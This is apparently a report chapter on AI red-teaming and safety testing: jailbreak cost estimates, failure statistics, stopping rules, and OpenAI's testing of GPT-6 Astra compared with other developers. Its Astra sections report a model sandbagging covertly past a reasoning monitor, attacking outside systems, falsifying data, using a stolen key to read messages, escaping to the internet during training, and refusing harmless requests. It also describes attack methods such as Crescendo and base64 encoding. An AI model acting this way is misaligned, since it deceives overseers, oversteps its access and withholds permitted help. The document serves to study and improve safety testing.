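FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measures robustness by the average dollar cost of a successful attack. It puts the cost for Grok at $24 in the cyber domain. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit, because testing found no successful attacks from which to calculate an average. A longer search that also found none would have raised that limit.

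By the rule of three, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, at most about 0.3% of the pool are universal jailbreaks. At that limit, a pool of 100 million would contain 300,000 of them, and someone who drew another 500 attacks at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. Grok's rate of 6.3% is about 20 times the limit, so the result shows a real difference between the models.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. For Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Predicting the expert's success rate from the random search would have underestimated it by a factor of 12 for Grok and about 26 for Gemini. The expert's 500 attacks also failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they reflect one person's ideas about what works.

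Random search was a better guide to where the weaknesses were. For Grok and Gemini, random attacks did best in largely the same domains as the expert did. So a small team could run a cheap random search first and use the results to decide where a specialist should spend a few days.

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers because they would have cost too much at this scale. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with the best results.

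The grader also made errors. In a sample of 600 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack that scored 75% would really have worked on about 98% of requests. The rates probably vary, because a full and detailed answer should be easier to recognise, but the counts in the table are still likely to be too low. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, though they don't think this affects the comparison between models. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

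### Attackers who adapt, and longer conversations

A static test such as FAR.AI's tends to understate what an adaptive attacker can do, because its attacks don't change when they fail. But adaptive tests can go out of date. In the Opus 4.5 card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each computer-use task and never succeeded when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons for longer before acting. In response, Anthropic promised to develop stronger attacks. Eight months later, the Opus 5 card reported that an attacker built with the same tool had succeeded on seven of 14 tasks against Opus 4.8 with thinking on. This could be because the attacker had improved, the later model was weaker in this respect, or the tasks had changed.

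Like the Gray Swan contest, an adaptive test can make a system look weaker than it would be in practice. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers practise directly on the test scenarios and get many attempts, while a real attacker is more likely to be detected with each attempt.

A paper published by Anthropic on 13 November criticises tests based on single prompts and refusal rates, according to the newspaper Business Standard. A model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. In the paper's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people, even though each question may look harmless.

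Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to the answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also recommends counting unnecessary refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail a distressed person who needed a sympathetic reply and directions to human support.

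If a test counts a conversation as failed after one bad answer, the failure rate depends on the conversation's length. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations. A developer using such a test should therefore publish the number of turns, for the same reason that it should publish the number of attempts.

Results from Cisco, which sells AI security products, suggest that attacks can succeed much more often when spread over several turns than when made in a single prompt. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) describes a model for which the attack success rate was 2.19% with single prompts and 11.16% over several turns. Across all the models tested, the rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for longer conversations. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied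 on single-prompt results could choose a model that is more vulnerable than its competitors in longer conversations.

### From a small test to mass use

Even a model that almost never fails can fail often once enough people use it. If a firm tests 1,000 conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. With a million similar conversations a week, that would mean as many as 3,000 failures a week. A small firm cannot test a million conversations to narrow the range.

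*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal on the first try may produce a harmful answer on the hundredth. The researchers therefore estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, instead of recording one pass or fail. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much higher.

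The forecast depends on how quickly the danger grows among the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers found that, for large n, it roughly follows this pattern:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

The constants C and c are estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test. In practice, −ln Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

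Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts produces no harmful answers. The team then estimates that the worst prompt in 100 would give a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 would give one once in 10,000 tries. If Q is the chance of a harmful answer on each try, −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will give a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The team can therefore expect harmful answers after release that it never saw in testing.

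To estimate the chance of at least one failure across many different prompts, the researchers generalise the earlier formula. They multiply together each prompt's chance of not causing a failure and subtract the result from one. The estimate can be high even when no single prompt is especially likely to cause a failure.

Most of the experiments used Claude models from 2024. For questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used a much smaller sample to forecast the danger of the worst prompt among as many as 90,000. With samples of 900 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts.

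Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten may tell a developer whether to expect one failure a year or one a day. The forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt or users who start using the model for something new. The largest deployment they simulated was also small compared with a popular product, so forecasting for billions of uses would mean extending the pattern well beyond the range they checked.

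Running every prompt many times is expensive. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each in their most realistic experiment. A small firm could borrow the idea, without attempting a forecast, by running the ten prompts that came closest to causing a leak 100 times each. If one of them causes a mail leak in two of its 100 runs, the firm has found a flaw that a single run would probably have missed.

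### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

The methods so far estimate how often known kinds of failure will occur. A team that keeps finding problems also needs to know whether it is still discovering new kinds or only repeating old ones. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough answer from the team's own records:

chance that the next finding is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total findings

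Suppose testers have recorded 60 findings and sorted them into kinds, nine of which appear only once. The next finding then has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. If one of the 60 findings were removed at random, there would be a nine in 60 chance that it was the only example of its kind, and so unlike any of the other 59. The next finding relates to the existing 60 in much the same way, so its chance of being new is about the same.

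The estimate can help a team decide whether to move on. If the email firm made those 60 findings in 30 hours, it is making two an hour and can expect about 0.3 new kinds an hour. If fixing a new kind of leak prevents $5,000 of harm on average, another hour is worth about $1,500. That is more than the $800 an hour the firm expected from testing for offensive output, so it should continue. If it later has 90 findings, with only three kinds found just once, and still makes two an hour, another hour is worth about $330, which is less than $800, so it should have moved on by then.

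Whether testing still seems to turn up new kinds of problem depends on how the team sorts its findings. The team will always seem to be discovering something if it treats every differently worded email as a new kind, and will soon seem to have finished if it puts every leak in one category. Sorting by the repair required is a sensible compromise, because the people fixing the system can treat two attacks as one problem if the same change would stop both.

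Good–Turing also assumes that the next finding will come from the same sort of testing. If one engineer has spent 30 hours on hidden text in emails, a low estimate means only that this engineer is running out of new results with this method. A colleague who starts with calendar invitations may find three new kinds of problem in an afternoon. The estimate doesn't show how serious the undiscovered problems are, either.

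### Choosing a stopping rule

None of these calculations can show that a system has no flaws left, so the team has to decide what will count as enough testing. It should decide this before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which stopping rule would give a convenient answer.

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of hours. This is easy to budget for and check, but it measures effort, and the same number of hours may be enough to break one system but not another. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though every system tested could still be broken. A five-hour test by the same people would have found jailbreaks in the earlier versions but not in the later ones. It would also have been too short for UK AISI's experts to break GPT-5.5, which took them six hours.

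The team can also stop after a certain number of hours without a new finding, which lets it spend longer on a product that keeps failing. But a short period without findings is weak evidence that few problems remain. If new findings arrive at random and at a steady rate, a version of the rule of three applies to time, so ten hours without one are still consistent with an average of one every three hours or so. The testers may also be tired or short of ideas. Before stopping, the team should give the system to someone who hasn't tested it yet, or at least try a different class of attack.

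Under a cost-to-break target, the team keeps testing and repairing until an attack would cost more than a chosen amount. This follows from Microsoft's argument that an attack should cost more than it is worth to the attacker. It is the only one of these rules that directly accounts for what the attacker can afford, but the cost is difficult to measure. The team needs either several successful attacks, to average their cost, or a very large number of failures. It also has to include the attacker's labour in addition to the computing bill.

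The right target depends on who is attacking. Having to spend $14,200 on a search would deter a bored teenager, but not a well-funded group that wanted help with a weapon. A universal jailbreak is also reusable, so one person may pay to find it and thousands may then copy it for free. A developer that sets a target for severe harms should compare the cost of finding an attack with its value to everyone who might use it.

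The last rule is that testing can't end while a severe finding remains unresolved. Unlike a limit on hours, this rule makes the release depend on what the testers found. On its own, however, it gives teams a reason to test less, since a team that runs no tests has no severe findings. The team also has to define "severe" and "resolved" in advance, or someone under pressure to launch may redefine them. A finding should count as resolved only when the original attack and variations on it fail against the repaired version.

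For a small budget, the best stopping rule combines a fixed number of hours with a requirement that no severe findings remain unresolved. The ranking by expected harm sets the hours for each test, but the team moves to the next test early after a quiet period or a low Good–Turing estimate. A small firm usually can't measure the cost of breaking its product well enough to use it as a target. A frontier developer testing for catastrophic misuse has more reason to set such a target, provided it uses skilled testers who adapt their attacks and doesn't rely on random search.

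Suppose the ten-person firm discovers after 20 hours that an attacker can trick its assistant into forwarding bank statements. It adds a step that asks the user to approve any message to a new address, then has software try 300 variations of the attack. At five cents per attempt, the retest costs $15. If all 300 fail, the firm has reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% of similar variations would work. The firm should keep a few of its 60 hours free for retests. If the repair doesn't work and the hours run out, it can still release the assistant with email sending switched off.

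## How the largest frontier developers run their testing

A frontier developer has the resources to look for attacks that the ten-person email firm would have to ignore, but it still has to decide where to look. The largest developers rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra testing and stronger safeguards. For example, weeks before anyone outside OpenAI could use GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September 2026, the company changed how it handled the model because of a threshold.

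### The threshold behind Astra's testing

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company tracks a capability when its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological risks did not yet meet them, so OpenAI put these in a separate research group.

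OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for each tracked area. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a High model. For a Critical model it also requires them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

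On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and tightened its controls without waiting for proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to all Astra work involving tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

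OpenAI then had to find out whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. The score is less impressive than it looks, because in one task described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much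 better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, although the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. It took Astra another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

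An outside test by Irregular gave less clear results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different targets and possibly different amounts of time and computing. The results show how much judgement it takes to apply a condition that includes the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

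Testing against a threshold also depends on the model performing as well as it can. To test whether Astra could hide its ability, OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

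Astra was instructed to underperform in the experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it does so by choice. The result matters more for the thresholds Astra did not reach than for the one it did, because a model could in principle score low on purpose in biology or AI research, but it can't fake the ability to break into a browser.

### From the threshold to a list of attacks

Because of the Critical finding, OpenAI had to prevent two kinds of cyberattack on well-protected systems: those by criminals using Astra, and those Astra carries out without being asked. For criminal use, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

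In each scenario, OpenAI asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It assessed whole campaigns because an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several accounts. It prioritised jailbreaks that work on many tasks, but also tracked narrower failures if they would help with an important step in a severe attack.

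In biology, Astra was High but not Critical, so the main concern was instead a novice trying to produce a known threat. OpenAI expects that such a person would need repeated help, tailored to whatever had just gone wrong in the laboratory. A single forbidden answer that gets past a safeguard therefore matters less than a method of getting such answers for weeks. OpenAI tested its safeguards with three scenarios it had written, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It keeps the details private but has shown them to selected outsiders.

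### Old jailbreaks, variations and new searches

OpenAI used automated red teaming to test Astra's cyber and biological safeguards. The software replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, tried systematic variations on known attacks, and searched for new methods. It attacked the model with its safeguards in place, and much of the testing used information the public can't see, including Astra's written reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies.

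OpenAI retested old cyber jailbreaks on Astra to check whether the model agreed to help and, using ExploitBench, whether the jailbroken model could produce a working attack. The second check is sensible because a jailbreak can get past a refusal and still give the attacker nothing useful, for example if its contorted wording makes the model worse at the task.

Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations led to a qualifying attack on the benchmark. However, the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against them, which it says it is still testing. It would have missed these failures if it had tested only the previously reported jailbreaks.

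One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or 1,000 chips running for just over eight days. The figure excludes the computing used by the models attacking Astra. OpenAI adds that better attackers such as GPT-Red achieve more with the same computing, so a developer that reports more hours has not necessarily tested better.

OpenAI also wrote a new test in response to the Hugging Face incident. It took some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, where a model could steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult tasks. The test is still a good use of an incident, since few people would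 have thought of it a year earlier.

### The rise from 59% to 91.5%

OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of nearly four-fifths. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests in the evaluations or the number of attempts each evaluation allowed.

The figures probably come from a static test described in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI told attacking models, including GPT-Red, to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and they wrote a fixed set of difficult prompts. OpenAI says it therefore expected the earlier models to refuse less often. This comparison favours Astra, because a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would also do better than the earlier models on prompts written to attack those models.

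The improvement is more believable because half the test's prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. If the 91.5% comes from this test, Astra refused at least 83% of that attacker's prompts, even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attackers. A separate score for the unfamiliar half would have been more useful than the combined figure.

OpenAI also tested models against adaptive attackers that changed their approach over several turns. These too differed from the attackers used in training. For each number of attempts allowed, a model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

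It seems clear that Astra refuses jailbreaks more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but how much more reliably it would refuse a new kind of attack is uncertain. The test left out the filters and monitors around the model, so the 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would get through in the product. A determined criminal can also keep trying, so the chance of stopping one is not 91.5%.

### What outsiders tested

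Four private red-teaming companies attacked Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI gave them an interface that showed which safeguard had blocked each attempt, so they could probe the weak points more systematically than a customer could. The testers judged a jailbreak's severity first by how much forbidden help it unlocked, then by how much ability the model lost in the process. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may have found lesser ones.

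SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the biological safeguards with its own collection of harmful and harmless requests.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra still gave some substantive answer to about one in six of the requests it should have refused, although these answers can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. It also refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can improve the result in the first row by making a model refuse more of everything, so the two rows should be read together. Gray Swan tested prompt injection and found Astra considerably harder to hijack than its predecessor.

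UK AISI examined whether Astra would attack outsiders without being asked. The testers simulated difficult cyber tasks in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked software suppliers outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

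Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo believes the low rates of bad behaviour are not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and the short test.

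The outside testing of Astra looks quite different from OpenAI's earlier programme for GPT-4o in 2024, which used more than 100 external testers in four phases. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, those testers spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. The results for Astra come from specialist organisations, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people they assigned, so the number of testers may have risen or fallen. A few specialists are better than a broad group of speakers at judging whether an attack on a browser works, but worse at finding offensive or biased answers in different languages.

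Short deadlines were already being reported in April 2025, when City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Apollo's three days suggest that some outside testers still get very little time, although OpenAI's own work on Astra lasted much longer.

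### How the findings changed the product

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to give the advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, then to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users get the model with its full cyber safeguards, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more.

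For testing, each of these arrangements is a different product. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable when it ran with the standard safeguards, and 92% when it ran with Daybreak Blue. Those demonstrations help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but a criminal who steals a trusted account may not need a jailbreak to get them. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model.

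The company added monitoring for harmful actions that Astra takes on its own initiative. The monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but for some requests through OpenAI's API it can only send an alert, because the system cannot link separate requests into one conversation. A test in the ChatGPT app would therefore overstate the protection that some business customers have.

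### Reviews before training, internal use and release

The Critical finding affected Astra while it was still inside the company. OpenAI's employees use new models to write code and run experiments, and models in training already work with software tools. A dangerous model can do damage in either setting before it has any customers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so testing just before release is too late for these risks.

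OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table combines this account with the description of internal use in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most | What testers need to find out |
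|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Can the model get out, or contact other agents? |
| Internal use | The wider internet, company messages, code and infrastructure | The model's own good behaviour, system controls and live monitoring | Does it bypass restrictions or send data to the wrong place? |
| Release | Customers' data and tools, and attackers' messages | The model's own good behaviour and system controls | Can outsiders turn it to harmful uses? |

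OpenAI orders its testing according to how much it knows about the model. During training, the company can't yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies on containing it. Its strongest models continuously attack the containment by trying to reach the internet or agents they are not supposed to contact. By release, containment is no longer practical because customers want the model to do things.

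IT之家 reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough to do.

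OpenAI added an evaluation that could block internal use of Astra, followed by a period of restricted access, before most employees could use the model as a coding assistant. It also simulated internal use by giving Astra 54,218 tasks that employees had given to other models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read company messages. This happened without a jailbreak, and an attack on the finished product might never have revealed it.

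Outside assessors are also starting earlier. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern training and internal use. The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The commentator praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

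The review at each stage is only as strict as the standard it applies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. There are good reasons to update a policy that dates largely from 2023, but if the new version moves a threshold, OpenAI should explain which models the change would have affected.

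### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, and it has acted before it was certain a model had crossed one. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its testing also covers subjects with no such threshold, such as scams and conversations about suicide.

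Anthropic reports prompt injection results separately for coding, browsing and operating a computer. This is useful because the same model can resist planted instructions well in one setting and badly in another. A single average would have hidden that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in the browser with the strongest safeguards on, but not every attack when operating a computer.

Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack safeguards before launch. In early 2025, it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak in a prototype filter system. That May, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a newer version it had not yet deployed. Participants in these programmes act more like patient criminals than testers on a short contract do, because they can spend weeks on an idea and earn nothing if it fails.

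Anthropic's outside partners include Irregular for cyber evaluations and Gray Swan for prompt injection. Anthropic now requires live monitoring of partners' cyber tests, which makes the tests safer but may limit which outsiders can run them, since a small research group may not have the staff to watch every run.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI research. The company runs early-warning evaluations and sets an alert below the dangerous level to give itself time to prepare. The September 2025 version requires a safety case before external launch once a model reaches certain levels. It also requires one for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. For Gemini 3, released that November, Google gave UK AISI early access and obtained assessments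 from Apollo and two security companies, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts with the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta writes scenarios that could lead to those outcomes, then assesses whether a model would help someone carry them out. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and the risk couldn't be mitigated, Meta would stop development.

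xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, contains something rarer, a numerical target. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about topics such as biological weapons. An outsider with the same requests could check this easily, but the result would depend on how the requests were worded. A model can refuse nearly everything in such a test and still have universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI's random search found more often in xAI's Grok 4.5 than in any other model it tested.

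These three policies date from 2025, and developers revise such documents often. They are a better guide to how each company decides what to test than to the testing it did on its latest model.

| Developer | What triggers deeper testing | Attacks or harms covered | Outside testers | Stated scale | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in a tracked area | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, unauthorised actions, evading monitors | Four private companies, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, Apollo, UK AISI | 200,000 chip-hours for part of the automated work; three days for Apollo | Total effort; details of the biological scenarios |
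| Anthropic | A capability threshold that it can't rule out | Jailbreaks, prompt injection by type of product, harmful long conversations | Irregular, Gray Swan, bounty hunters | 183 people and over 3,000 hours in one 2025 programme | Staff hours behind each result |
| Google DeepMind | An early-warning alert | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, AI research | UK AISI, Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis for Gemini 3 | None in the framework | Hours and testers for each release |
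| Meta | Help with a written catastrophe scenario | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Irregular, for cyber evaluations | None in the framework | Hours and testers for each release |
| xAI | Restricted requests and tests of the model's honesty | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | FAR.AI, in its comparison of four developers | A target of under one answer in 20 | Hours and testers for each release |

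### What a large budget buys

The largest developers can pay for people who can recognise a serious failure and for test material that can't have been in the model's training data. For its newest biology evaluations, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results from scientific collaborators, so Astra had to predict the outcomes instead of recalling them. A small developer that relies on public benchmarks can't easily tell whether its model is predicting an answer or recalling it from training.

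A company that trains the model can also test it without safeguards. Otherwise, refusals can obscure what the model can do. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63.3%, compared with an expert score of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere between 63.3% and 90%, so it could be above or below the expert score. A version trained not to refuse would have given a clearer answer. OpenAI used one for its evaluations of Critical biological capability, but a firm that rents Astra cannot.

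Repeated rounds with the same testers may be the most valuable testing a developer can buy. The four private companies have worked on several OpenAI launches, so they already know its policies and safeguards and can refine attacks that nearly worked last time. A specialist hired for three days may spend the first day learning how the product works.

OpenAI says that choosing thresholds for its newest biology evaluations was difficult, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. More money would pay for a larger survey, but the experts would still be guessing about a capability that no model has yet had.

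Developers also can't easily obtain tests that a capable model doesn't recognise as tests. Astra's outputs mentioned being evaluated more often than its predecessor's did on the simulated internal tasks, even though those tasks came from real work. This mainly affects tests of how a model behaves when left alone. Jailbreak tests are less affected, because a working exploit is a success whether or not the model recognised the test.

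Even well-funded testing doesn't find every jailbreak. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. Its rapid-response team is meant to handle those that testers miss.

### Practice and disclosure

OpenAI has published far more about Astra than the table contains for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI tested more. Companies use frameworks to describe what they intend to do with any model, and system cards to report what they did with a particular one. Even the Astra system card is only a summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI omitted details from the card that could help attackers. When a detail is missing, the company may have skipped the test, run it without reporting it, or reported it elsewhere.

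Some policy differences commit the companies to different actions. OpenAI allows development of a Critical model to continue if the safeguards are adequate. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it made a catastrophe possible and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. OpenAI defines the dangerous level mainly by what the model can do, while Meta defines it by whether the model would enable a particular scenario, so the same model could reach that level under one company's policy and not the other's.

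Tests that apply the same attacks to every developer's model are the best check on the companies' own accounts. FAR.AI's comparison found large differences in how easily the attacks succeeded, but it did not measure how much effort each company had put into testing. A developer might test for thousands of hours and fix few of the flaws it finds, or its training method might happen to make its model robust.

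The most useful detail a developer could add to its account of testing is often a short one. OpenAI says that four experienced companies found no jailbreak that met its criteria. It describes their access and how they judged severity, but its account of their work doesn't say how long they spent. Finding no such jailbreak in 2,000 hours would be much stronger evidence than finding none in 20, and publishing the number would barely help an attacker.

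## How smaller companies test the models they train

Smaller developers usually describe their adversarial testing in one section of a technical report, next to the scores for mathematics and coding. Their finances vary widely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the Chinese developer Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. A company with that market value could sell shares to raise far more for testing than its revenue suggests. Ai2, a non-profit research institute that also trains its own models, has no shares to sell.

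### What they publish

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used the free tool Promptfoo to test its open-weight model Kimi K2. According to its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the tests covered harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. The testers tried plain requests, requests encoded in base64, prompt injections, and an iterative jailbreak, in which software keeps revising the request. They also used Crescendo, a conversation that starts innocently and escalates. Human reviewers checked the results. The table shows how often each model passed the tests on crime.

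| Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Base64 | 97.0% | 89.4% | 84.8% | 98.5% |
| Prompt injection | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
| Iterative jailbreak | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Crescendo | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

All four models would have looked safe if Moonshot had tested them only with plain requests. The other attacks revealed more, but Moonshot used very few prompts for them. It generated three for each pairing of subject and method, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. The Crescendo results are consistent with a total of 66 prompts across the 11 criminal subjects. If that total is right, Qwen3 passed only two more prompts than Kimi K2, 39 compared with 37.

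Chemical and biological weapons together made up one of the 11 subjects, which would mean six prompts per method. Even if a model refused all six, the attack's true success rate could be almost 40%. Some passes may also mean little, because Moonshot found that repeated rewriting could remove an attack's original meaning.

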